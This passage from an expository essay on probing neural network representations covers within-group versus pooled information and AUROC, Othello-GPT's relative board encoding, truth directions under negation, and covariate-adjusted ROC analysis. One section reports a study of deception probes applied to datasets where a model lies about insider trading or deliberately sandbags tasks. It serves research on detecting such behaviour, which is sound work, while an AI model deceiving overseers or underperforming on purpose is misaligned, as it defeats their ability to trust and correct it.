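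The opposite happens when the target determines the group, as the name of a card determines its suit. In that case I(Y;G) is the whole entropy H(G), and I(Y;G|R) is H(G|R), the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing R. The right side of the identity becomes H(G|R) − H(G), which is −I(R;G), so

I(R;Y) = I(R;G) + I(R;Y|G).

Information about the full label consists of information about the group and information about the position within it. Conditioning on the group removes the first part, so a representation that keeps only the group, such as a card's suit, scores zero, just like one that keeps nothing.

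Conditioning never lowers accuracy, but it can lower information, because information measures improvement over a starting point. The card with both rank and suit has 100% accuracy either way, while its information falls from 4 bits to 2, since someone who already knows the suit has less left to learn. Conditioning also never increases the uncertainty that remains after seeing R, so H(Y|R,G) ≤ H(Y|R).

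The blindness to the group matters for methods that try to remove information during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, study a penalty on the information that a representation keeps about its input X within groups of class labels. They start from a similar split:

I(R;X) = I(R;G) + I(R;X|G).

Here the whole input replaces the target. This holds whenever the network computes R from the input alone, even if the input doesn't determine the group, because R then adds no information about the group once we know the input. The penalty acts on the second term, plus a term for the mismatch between each group's representations and a reference distribution for that group.

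Zhang and colleagues then construct representations containing information that the penalty doesn't measure. In the simplest case, the input consists of a group label and independent noise. One encoder outputs a constant, while another outputs the group label. Within each group, neither output carries any information about the input, but the second identifies the group. They extend this to any feature that the group determines, which a network can encode with zero penalty if the reference distributions match.

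Zhang and colleagues also show the reverse failure, in which two encoders keep the same total amount of information about the input but different amounts within groups. One outputs a fair-coin group label and the other outputs a fair-coin noise bit. Each keeps 1 bit in total, but the first keeps 0 bits within groups and the second keeps 1. Neither measurement can replace the other, so they add a second penalty on the total.

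Using both penalties raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, from 63.49% to 72.22% with 1% of the training data from a collection of blood-cell images. This is a good reason to try the method, but it isn't evidence that networks trained with only the within-group penalty hide information about the group. The mathematical result proves that such representations exist, but it doesn't show how often training produces them.

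### What changes for linear probes

A linear probe can also have a gap even when R contains all the information it needs. In Zhao and colleagues' two domains before the shift, the sign of the number reveals the domain, so an unrestricted probe has no gap. But a linear probe on a single number can only set one threshold and choose which side gets the answer 1. Its best overall accuracy is 75%, which it can reach, for example, by answering 1 above −1/2. This rule is always right in domain A and right half the time in domain B. A separate linear probe for each domain scores 100% in both.

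A gap between linear probes therefore means either that R has lost information about the group, or that R still contains it in a form that one linear probe can't combine with the other information in R. Training a probe to predict the group helps to tell these apart. If its predictions are correct 99% of the time, the best decoder has a gap of at most one percentage point, and anything beyond that is due to the limits of the linear probe.

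Giving a linear probe the group label doesn't always help either, because the label only moves the threshold, as in the exclusive-or. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with a continuous feature whose sign matches the answer in one group and is opposite to it in the other. The paper notes that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy in both groups at once, even with the group label.

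They also prove that, on some data, the best shared linear classifier has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than separate classifiers would, even when it receives the group label. The same is true of decision trees of bounded size. Although a tree can split on the group at its first branch, one that is only just large enough for one group's rule is too small to represent two different rules.

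The linear probe needs the products of the label and the representation as further inputs. With a group label of 0 or 1, its score becomes

w·R + g·(u·R) + v·g + b.

The direction is w in group 0 and w + u in group 1, so it can now reverse between groups. In the exclusive-or, for example, Y = R + G − 2RG, so the coefficient of R is 1 when G = 0 and −1 when G = 1. Fitting a direction for each group in this way is equivalent to training a separate linear probe for each group, so every added group requires estimating another full set of weights from that group's examples.

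### Conditional probing

Conditional probing gives the probe the label or another baseline B as an input, without the products. Hewitt and colleagues let a vector of zeros stand in for R in the baseline probe, so the gain from R is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

With the average negative log loss as the score, the difference in score between a probe given R and B and a probe given only B estimates the V-information that R adds to B. The probe family must allow a probe to ignore any of its inputs, which a linear probe can do by setting their weights to zero. Then the best probe with R and B does at least as well as the best one with B alone, although a trained probe may still do worse on held-out data.

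ELMo has one layer of context-free word vectors, which served as the baseline, and two layers that take context into account. When Hewitt and colleagues probed each contextual layer alone and subtracted the baseline's score, they found 0.20 bits about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the drop between the two layers. For named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa, conditioning didn't change the pattern across layers.

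All of these probes were linear, with a softmax to turn scores into probabilities. Using the group label as the baseline is therefore enough when only the thresholds differ between groups, as in the example where subjects fall below 0.95 in one language and below 0.05 in the other, but not when the direction reverses. A positive gain on held-out data is evidence that R adds something, but a gain of zero may only mean that the probe family was too small.

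The information identity still holds for a restricted family of probes, with V-information in place of mutual information, because every term compares losses for predicting the same target Y. The formula for a target that determines the group doesn't hold in general for such a family, because it replaces a loss for predicting Y with the uncertainty about G, and Y may be much easier or harder than G for those probes to predict.

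The size of a conditional gain also depends on how much the baseline leaves unexplained. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6*, shows this with small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight, using the studies' reported sampling variances as the baseline, and measured the share of variance explained (R²).

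On data from a different distribution than the training data, the gain from the representation fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that the full input could add to the baseline also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network recovered about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop does not show that the representation lost half its information. Garg could check these limits because the data were simulated. With real data, one has to estimate the upper limit by training probes on the full input, and an estimate that is too low makes the representation look better than it is.

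## Which trained networks encode a property relative to its group?

In work from 2022 and 2023, researchers found that a network trained on a board game encodes a property by opposite rules in two groups. This is still the clearest case, because the rules of the game determine the right answer for every probe.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move captures any line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the captured discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares in the order of play, without the board or the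 disc colours. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of the squares in every layer, while the best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

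Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer for each kind of probe:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
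| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The probes that scored 75% may have learned almost nothing about colour. Always answering "empty" is right 52.95% of the time, according to Li and colleagues. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right 52.95% + 47.05%/2, or about 76.5%, of the time. Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. After the first step of the first layer, the linear probe of Nanda and colleagues already separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

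The original linear probes did slightly better than this, at 79.6%. Assuming they identified every empty square, they got about 57% of the colours right. This may be because the player who just moved has gained discs, so a probe that can decode whose turn it is can predict the more common colour.

### Why the colours cancel out

Suppose that, for some square, the probe's score w·R is +1 when the disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". The same score then stands for different colours on different turns:

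| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Relative label | w·R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

A positive score w·R means a black disc when Black is to move and a white disc when White is. A linear probe for colour has to give w·R one fixed weight, so any weight that raises accuracy on Black's turns lowers it on White's. The probe can't correct for this by also reading whose turn it is, because colour is the exclusive-or of the relative label and the turn, which a linear probe can't compute.

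Black moves first and the players normally alternate, so the group label is whether the move number is odd or even. The original probing design pooled all the moves and didn't use this label.

Separate probes for the two groups confirm this explanation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained three linear probes, on odd moves, even moves and all moves, with black, white and empty as the labels. The odd and even probes had near-perfect accuracy on their own moves. Their directions were almost exact opposites, and each probe worked well on the other player's moves once he flipped its output, though less well in the corners. He measured this over 100 games, leaving out the first and last five moves of each, where the activations behave differently. The later paper relabelled the discs instead of training separate probes, which is tidier because one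 probe can then learn from every move.

The collapse affects only linear probes. Nonlinear probes recover the absolute colours with 98.7% accuracy, so Othello-GPT's representation contains the colours even though linear probes reach only 75%. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes extract the turn and the relative label and combine them.

A relative code is also easy for this network to build. Transformers move information between positions with attention heads, each of which copies selectively from earlier positions. According to *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, most heads in Othello-GPT attend mainly to moves an even number of steps back or mainly to moves an odd number of steps back. Since the players alternate, such a head picks out one player's moves without information about who plays black.

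### Does the network use the relative code?

Nanda and colleagues tested this by editing the network's activations in 1,000 unfinished games. In each game they picked one disc to switch sides, added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the edit, because they still fitted the old board, and 0.10 with it. A more complex method from Li and colleagues, which repeatedly adjusts the activations until a nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, left 0.12 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

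This is much stronger evidence than the probe scores, because the edited network's moves suited the disc's new owner. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers (2023)* reports that similar linear edits in certain layers also changed the predicted moves of newly trained models. In the deeper models, the board generally became easier to read linearly in later layers.

More recent work has studied the individual neurons that use the board representation. Nanda had discovered the relative code through one such neuron, in layer 5. It seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. In relative terms this is a single pattern, with the opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own on E2.

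In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its activity from the mine, yours or empty status of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, trees of depth four explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To test whether these neurons matter, they switched off those whose rules matched a particular pattern that makes a square legal. Away from the centre of the board, the model's probability for that square fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the square legal.

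The study shows that relative labels are enough to describe nearly half of the layer. It didn't compare these trees with trees that use black and white, so it doesn't show which labels work better. A tree based on colour would also need whose turn it is as an input, and would often need two versions of the same rule.

### Truth and negation

Truth probes in language models are a less clear example. Researchers have trained many of these probes to tell true statements from false ones, hoping to detect when a model produces a statement that its activations represent as false. The group label here is polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative ("The city of Paris is in France") or negated ("The city of Paris is not in France"). Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that an earlier truth probe, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones.

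Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, along with a negated version of each. They recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the last token of each statement, in layer 12 of the network. Then they fitted the model

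R ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average for that topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both groups. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way.

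On topics left out of the fit, t_G gave an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. An AUROC of 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed, so t_P carries just as much information about negated statements, with the opposite sign.

For a probe with weights w, the model predicts how far apart the true and false statements lie in each group. The difference between their average scores is

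2(w·t_G + w·t_P) for affirmative statements, and
2(w·t_G − w·t_P) for negated statements.

Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't determine how much it relies on t_G or t_P, because both directions separate true statements from false ones. If w·t_P is larger than w·t_G, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones and labels them backwards. Training on both groups can find weights for which w·t_P is zero, so the same rule works for affirmative and negated statements. Othello-GPT's code for colour behaves as if t_G were missing, so a linear probe has no direction that identifies colour on both players' turns.

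A single logistic regression probe trained on a balanced mixture of both polarities reached 94.6% accuracy on topics it hadn't seen. Bürger and colleagues found that the two polarities need slightly different thresholds, so their classifier estimates the polarity from the activations and adjusts for it. It scored 93.9% on the same test, no better than logistic regression. But on replies from role-playing scenarios, some of which gave the model an incentive to lie, it scored 93.8%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. That test used only 104 clear-cut replies, which one of the researchers sorted.

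*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction (2026)* uses a simpler way to separate the two directions. Each fact appears in true and false versions, both affirmative and negated. The difference between the average true and false activations gives a truth direction t_A for affirmative statements and another, t_N, for negated ones. Their sum is proportional to t_G and their difference to t_P. If t_A and t_N were equal, t_P would vanish and the truth direction wouldn't depend on polarity. If they were exact opposites, t_G would vanish and truth would be encoded relative to polarity, as colour in Othello-GPT is encoded relative to the player to move.

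### The answer depends on the layer

The balance between the two directions changes across the network's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. Probes in the middle layers generalised well to the negated statements.

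Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. In layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. In layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a stage of the computation rather than a universal property of how language models represent truth.

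The early probes may detect whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris" and "France" match in both the affirmative and the negated sentence, but the match makes the first sentence true and the second false. An early layer could represent the match before the network has combined it with the word "not". The probes have been described as capturing surface features such as polarity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each group.

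The near-zero AUROC also doesn't show that every linear probe fails in these early layers. In layer 7, t_G already explains about 10% of the variance, so a probe trained on both polarities might do well even there.

Other studies disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they set different standards:

- *Truth-value judgment in language models (2024)* describes earlier tests in which truth probes failed on negated statements even when the training data included some. This would be a failure of pooled training, and it conflicts with the high accuracy that logistic regression reached on mixed data.
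- *Probing the Geometry of Truth (2025)* puts forward the hypothesis that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It counts transfer from affirmative to negated statements as successful if the AUROC is above 0.5, which is a low bar.
- *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models (2025)* starts from contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels. The method looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Polarity-aware probing adds a check on whether the probe stays consistent when the polarity is inverted.
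- *Social Priors (2026)* fits the model of Bürger and colleagues to Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, in layer 49. The resulting t_G has an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and 1.0 within negated ones.

We would expect the last result if t_G dominates in later layers. But both scores compare only statements of the same polarity, so they don't test whether one threshold works for both polarities.

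### When a probe doesn't carry over to new data

A probe's failure in a new group doesn't necessarily mean that the groups encode the property differently, though it is often taken as a sign that they do. Deception probes show why. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate honest from deceptive replies in short role-playing scenarios, then applied it to three other datasets. In two, the model acts as a trader with inside information. It reports how it made a trade in one, and confirms that it didn't use such information in the other. In the third dataset, the model is instructed to underperform deliberately on some tasks (sandbagging).

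The role-playing probe reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained and tested on each target dataset scored higher, at 0.936 and 0.950 on the two trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. So deception was linearly readable within every dataset, but the role-playing probe missed most of it in the sandbagging data.

The 0.606 doesn't measure the gap between within-group and overall accuracy, because the probe was trained on only one group. Suppose R consists of two numbers, a and b. In the role-playing data both numbers track deception, while in the sandbagging data only a does. A probe trained on role-playing might rely mostly on b, and would then do badly on sandbagging. A probe trained on both datasets would learn to use a and do well on both. Overall accuracy can collapse only if no number in R, and no combination of them,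 tracks deception across both datasets.

Yoo and Skapars found something close to such a direction. They broke the role-playing activations down into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and kept the first 100. They then used labelled examples from a target dataset to search for a small set of components on which a probe does well there, but trained the probe's weights only on the role-playing data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-playing data therefore contained the right direction, but ordinary training did not find it.

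Because the search used target labels, these scores are an upper limit on what transfer can achieve. In a second method, which used no target data, a language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, and rated how well the component was likely to generalise. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

The study doesn't show that one probe could work on all four datasets, because each target had its own set of components and Yoo and Skapars didn't train a probe on the pooled data. It also covers only one model and one source dataset, with only 59 honest replies to train on.

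A truth probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, but a probe trained on both works, so the first probe only failed to transfer. Probes can also fail to transfer between topics. After removing both t_G and t_P from the activations, Bürger and colleagues could still train a linear probe to separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. Any probe trained on one topic can pick these up.

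The transfer score helps distinguish the cases. An AUROC near 0, as with negated statements in early layers, suggests that the rule is reversed. An AUROC near 0.5, as with sandbagging, means that the probe's direction is mostly unrelated to the property there. Only a reversal gives reason to suspect that a pooled probe would fail, and testing that requires training one.

### When the exclusive-or has its own direction

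A network can close the gap between within-group and overall accuracy for linear probes by computing the exclusive-or itself. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, t_P carries τ·p, the product of the truth and polarity labels. Since the labels are +1 and −1, the product is positive when they match and negative when they differ, so it equals their exclusive-or up to a change of sign. A linear probe in layer 12 can therefore read truth, polarity and their exclusive-or.

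Truth can itself be seen as an exclusive-or. If m is +1 when the city and the country match and −1 when they don't, a statement is true when m·p is +1. A linear probe can read truth across both polarities in the middle layers because the network has, in effect, multiplied m by p and given the result a direction of its own, t_G. This takes very little machinery. For two features A and G with values 0 and 1,

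A xor G = max(0, A − G) + max(0, G − A),

and each term is something a single neuron can compute.

Truth is a useful feature for a language model to compute. It is less clear whether networks also encode one feature relative to another when the two are unrelated. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, claimed that if a language model represents two features linearly, it will also represent their exclusive-or linearly, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. Samuel Marks reported in a 2024 forum post that he had set out to disprove this claim, but his experiments supported it.

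If large language models widely make the exclusive-or of two features linearly readable, a linear probe trained on mixed groups should seldom collapse completely in them. Why they do so is open to dispute. A network may compute such combinations because some are useful and there is no way to tell in advance which. The combinations may also be a by-product, since a wide layer of neurons with random weights will usually have this effect when the two features are clear. In that case the direction may be faint, and finding it with a probe doesn't show whether the network uses it.

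Othello-GPT counts against the strongest version of the claim. The network represents whether a disc is "mine", and whose turn it is follows from the position in the sequence, yet linear probes for their exclusive-or, the disc's colour, barely beat chance. Legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so the network can predict them without representing colour. It is also far smaller than a language model, with 512 numbers in each representation compared with 4,096 in LLaMA3-8B, and it has to track 64 squares at once. Either colour's irrelevance to legal moves or the limited space in the representation could explain why colour has no direction of its own.

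## Why do ranking scores within groups differ from pooled ones?

A linear probe for colour fails on Othello-GPT because the direction that means "black" reverses from one turn to the next. Even when the direction is the same everywhere, a probe can rank examples perfectly within each group but badly overall if some groups have higher scores than others.

### Pairs within groups and pairs between groups

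AUROC compares every positive example with every negative one, so for any fixed score we can divide the comparisons into those within a group and those between groups. If the groups are languages, with subjects as positives and objects as negatives, some comparisons pair a subject and an object from the same language, and others pair a subject from one language with an object from another.

Let A_gh be the AUROC over the pairs whose positive comes from group g and whose negative comes from group h. Then

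pooled AUROC = Σ P(g | Y = 1) · P(h | Y = 0) · A_gh,

where the sum runs over all combinations of g and h, including g = h. The two probabilities are the share of positives that come from g and the share of negatives that come from h. Their product is the fraction of all positive-negative pairs that are of this kind. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove this decomposition and call the terms with two different groups "xAUC", for cross-group AUROC.

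If m groups have equal size and the same proportion of positives, only 1/m of the pairs lie within a group. With 24 languages, that is about 4%.

He and colleagues rearrange the sum for two groups to isolate the gap:

pooled − within = c · (cross − within).

Here c is the fraction of pairs that cross groups, "cross" is the AUROC over those pairs, and "within" is the AUROC over same-group pairs. The pooled AUROC is therefore lower than the within-group AUROC exactly when the probe ranks cross-group pairs worse than same-group pairs. The "within" term is an average, so it can be 0.5 when the AUROC is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, as in a reversed encoding. For this reason, He and colleagues advise looking at each group separately.

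### Groups at different levels

Suppose group A's negatives score 0 and its positives 1, while group B's negatives score 2 and its positives 3. The groups are equally large, and half of each is positive. There are four equally common kinds of pair:

| Positive from | Negative from | Scores | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 and 0 | Yes |
| B | B | 3 and 2 | Yes |
| B | A | 3 and 0 | Yes |
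| A | B | 1 and 2 | No |

AUROC is 1 within each group but 0.75 when the groups are pooled. A single threshold also classifies at most 75% of the pooled examples correctly. A threshold between 0 and 1 misclassifies B's negatives, and one between 2 and 3 misclassifies A's positives, so both reach 75%. A threshold between 1 and 2 makes both errors and is right only half the time.

With more groups, the pooled score falls further. Let a third group score 4 and 5, a fourth 6 and 7, and so on up to m groups. Same-group pairs make up 1/m of the total and are all in the right order. A cross-group pair is in the right order only if the positive comes from the higher group, which is true half the time. The pooled AUROC is therefore

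1/m + (1 − 1/m)/2 = 1/2 + 1/(2m).

The best single threshold has an accuracy equal to the pooled ranking score. It can separate one group perfectly, but it classifies everything in the lower-scoring groups as negative and everything in the higher-scoring groups as positive, so it gets only half of those examples right. With ten groups, the accuracy and the pooled ranking score are both 0.55, barely above chance.

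This is the lowest pooled result possible for a score that ranks perfectly within equally large, balanced groups. For a positive and a negative from each of two groups, A and B, at least one of the two cross-group comparisons is always right. If A's positive scores below B's negative, then B's positive must score above A's negative, because each group's positive scores above its own negative.

The pooled score can be much lower if the groups contain positives and negatives in different proportions. If 95% of all positives in the two-group example are in A and 95% of all negatives are in B, about 90% of positive-negative pairs match a positive that scores 1 with a negative that scores 2. The pooled AUROC is then about 0.10, although it is still 1 within each group. A linear probe trained on the pooled data would reverse the direction, raising the pooled AUROC to 0.90 and lowering the AUROC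 within each group to 0.

None of these examples loses any information. A score of 2 identifies both the group (B) and the answer (negative), and the rule "odd numbers are positive" is always right. A small neural network could learn this rule for a few groups. A linear probe could also succeed if the representation contained a second number for the group, say 0 for A and 1 for B. Subtracting twice that number from the score would put both groups on the same scale and bring the pooled AUROC to 1. A low pooled AUROC for one score is therefore weak evidence about what the whole representation contains.

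### When the group alone gives a high score

Cross-group pairs can also raise the pooled AUROC. In the earlier sample of 2,000 nouns, language A has 950 subjects and 50 objects, and language B has 50 subjects and 950 objects. A probe that detects only the language might give every noun from A a score of 1 and every noun from B a score of 0. Within each language all the scores are tied, so AUROC is 0.5. But most subjects come from A and most objects come from B, so the subject scores higher than the object in most cross-language pairs.

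Let p₁ be the share of positives that belong to the group with the higher score and p₀ the share of negatives that do. The positive wins if it belongs to that group and the negative doesn't, and the two tie if they belong to the same group. Hence

AUROC = p₁(1 − p₀) + ½[p₁p₀ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₀)] = ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2.

With b = p₁ − p₀, the pooled AUROC is ½ + b/2. If b is negative, reversing the ranking gives ½ + |b|/2. In the sample of nouns, b is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the pooled AUROC is 0.95 even though the probe can't distinguish subjects from objects in either language.

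He and colleagues call ½ + |b|/2 the imputation ceiling because it is the highest AUROC achievable by inferring the target from the group label alone. They prove that if R contains no information about the target beyond what the label provides, no score computed from R can exceed this ceiling, even if the score also uses the label. An AUROC of 0.98 on the sample of nouns would therefore show that R contains information about grammatical role beyond what the language provides, unless the excess over the ceiling is due to chance in a small test set.

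Scores can carry information about the label within groups even when the pooled AUROC is below the ceiling, the highest AUROC that group membership alone can give. When 95% of positives were in group A and 95% of negatives in group B, the ceiling was 0.95. The linear probe reached only 0.90 on the pooled data, yet within each group its scores separated the classes completely, with every negative above every positive. In chest radiographs, He and colleagues found a real case where the scores held information within groups although the AUROC was below the ceiling.

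A strong association between target and group also makes the pooled AUROC insensitive to how well a probe ranks within groups. He and colleagues show that same-group pairs can make up at most 1 − |b| of all pairs, and in the sample of nouns they make up 9.5%. If a probe that detects the language also ranked every subject above every object within each language, its within-language AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1, but its pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.95 to 0.9975.

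### Recognising only the category

Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity face the same problem. They record someone's brain activity while the person looks at or imagines a picture, and a decoder produces an image from the recording. In a pairwise identification test, the decoder passes if its image resembles the true picture more than it resembles another picture from the test set. A decoder would pass 50% of the time by chance.

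Suppose a decoder recovers only the category of the picture, such as "bird" or "car", and there are K equally common categories. If the other picture comes from a different category, the decoder passes. If it comes from the same one, which happens 1/K of the time, the result is a coin toss. Its accuracy is

1 − 1/(2K),

which is 75% with two categories, 90% with five and 95% with ten. A score of 95% might suggest that the decoder recovers detailed pictures, but a decoder that always produced the same generic bird for every bird could reach it. If the alternatives came only from the true picture's own category, the same decoder would score 50%.

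With ten groups, only one comparison in ten is within a group. A score that is perfect within groups can therefore have a pooled AUROC of 0.55, and a decoder that is at chance within categories can reach 95%.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of the reconstruction of imagined pictures, calls this "identification inflation", a term taken from Shirakawa and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues are especially concerned about decoders that use a pretrained image generator, because the generator can produce a photorealistic picture that depends only weakly on the brain signal. Researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by generating many images and selecting the best. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of how much a reconstruction depends on the signal, with a within-category control, but they haven't validated the measure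 on independent data.

### Adjusting for a covariate

Medical statisticians studied both effects long before anyone probed a language model. In their work, the probe's score corresponds to a marker, such as the level of a protein in the blood, and the group label to a covariate, such as age or the hospital that ran the test.

An ROC curve plots the share of sick patients who test positive against the share of healthy patients who do, at every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, point out that a pooled curve assumes the same threshold for everyone. If older people have higher marker levels, this threshold will produce more false alarms among them than among younger people.

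Their covariate-adjusted curve lets the threshold vary between groups. For each false-alarm rate, say 10%, they set each group's threshold so that 10% of its healthy patients exceed it. They calculate what share of all sick patients exceed their own group's threshold. Replacing each patient's marker level with its percentile among healthy patients in the same group, and then drawing an ordinary pooled curve, gives the same result. In the example with scores from 0 to 3, every positive scores higher than all the negatives in its group, so the adjusted AUROC is 1.

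Janes and Pepe describe cases in which the pooled curve errs in each direction:

- If hospitals use different equipment, marker levels may shift equally for sick and healthy patients. When the hospital is unrelated to the disease, the pooled curve lies below the within-hospital curve. Radiologists have long known a version of this, in which pooling the ratings of several readers who use the scale differently makes a test look worse.
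- Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a marker for prostate cancer, tends to rise with age, and cancer patients tend to be older than healthy men. The pooled curve for PSA is therefore too optimistic, because part of its accuracy comes from age. PSA is also the illustration in the published version of the work, *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009).

They also warn that matching healthy and sick patients on a covariate such as age, as researchers often do, is not enough. Matching removes the advantage of guessing from age but leaves the shift in marker levels, so the pooled curve tends to be too low. Balanced probing datasets have the same limitation. With equally many subjects and objects in each language, b is 0 and the imputation ceiling is 0.5, but one language's scores may still be higher than another's.

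Giving a probe the group label as an input doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Janes and Pepe's examples, the marker and the covariate are both normally distributed, each averages 1.5 standard deviations higher in sick patients, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The AUROC works out to about 0.86 for each alone and for the best combination of the two. But among patients with the same covariate value, the marker's AUROC is only about 0.60. We therefore learn little about the marker from the combination's high score, just as we learn little about R from a high pooled AUROC for a probe that receives the label.

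*Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) recommends a different analysis for each of three ways a covariate can matter. If the covariate shifts the marker's values among healthy patients, the analysis should adjust for it. If it changes how well the marker separates sick from healthy patients, the ROC curve should be modeled as a function of the covariate. If it helps identify the sick, it should be combined with the marker to measure how much the marker adds. Anyone who finds a gap between a probe's pooled and within-group AUROC can check for the same three effects, and more than one may apply.

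### A level shift that the average conceals

Kallus and Zhou introduced cross-group AUROC to examine whether risk scores treat groups fairly. One of their datasets comes from the debate over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The tool's maker responded partly by pointing out that its AUROC was similar for Black and white people.

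Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk score on the COMPAS data, which covers 6,167 people. The score should rank people who didn't reoffend within two years above people who committed a violent offence. They computed the AUROC for each combination of groups on held-out data:

| Did not reoffend | Reoffended violently | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 |
| White | White | 0.701 |
| Black | White | 0.604 |
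| White | Black | 0.813 |

In the first two rows, the score is slightly more accurate for Black people. But it correctly ranks only 60% of pairs in which a Black person didn't reoffend and a white person did, compared with 81% when the races are switched. A method designed to optimise the ranking directly gave nearly the same cross-group figures, 0.599 and 0.827.

This is a milder form of the shift between groups A and B, where the cross-group figures were 0 and 1. Here the shift lowers one figure and raises the other, so their simple average is 0.709, close to the within-group average of 0.719. The pooled AUROC could therefore look normal despite a large shift. Looking at the cross-group figures separately is a better way to check whether a probe's scores are comparable across groups than comparing the pooled AUROC with the within-group one.

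Kallus and Zhou found the score well calibrated in each group, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. A calibrated score has to be lower on average in a group where recorded reoffending is more common, so the figures alone don't show whether the score is unfair.

### Grammatical sentences, alone and in pairs

The groups can also be as small as two sentences. Linguists often test language models with minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". If each pair is a group, the within-group AUROC is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. BLiMP, a standard English test set, has 67,000 such pairs. The pooled AUROC compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, so only one comparison in 67,000 is within a pair.

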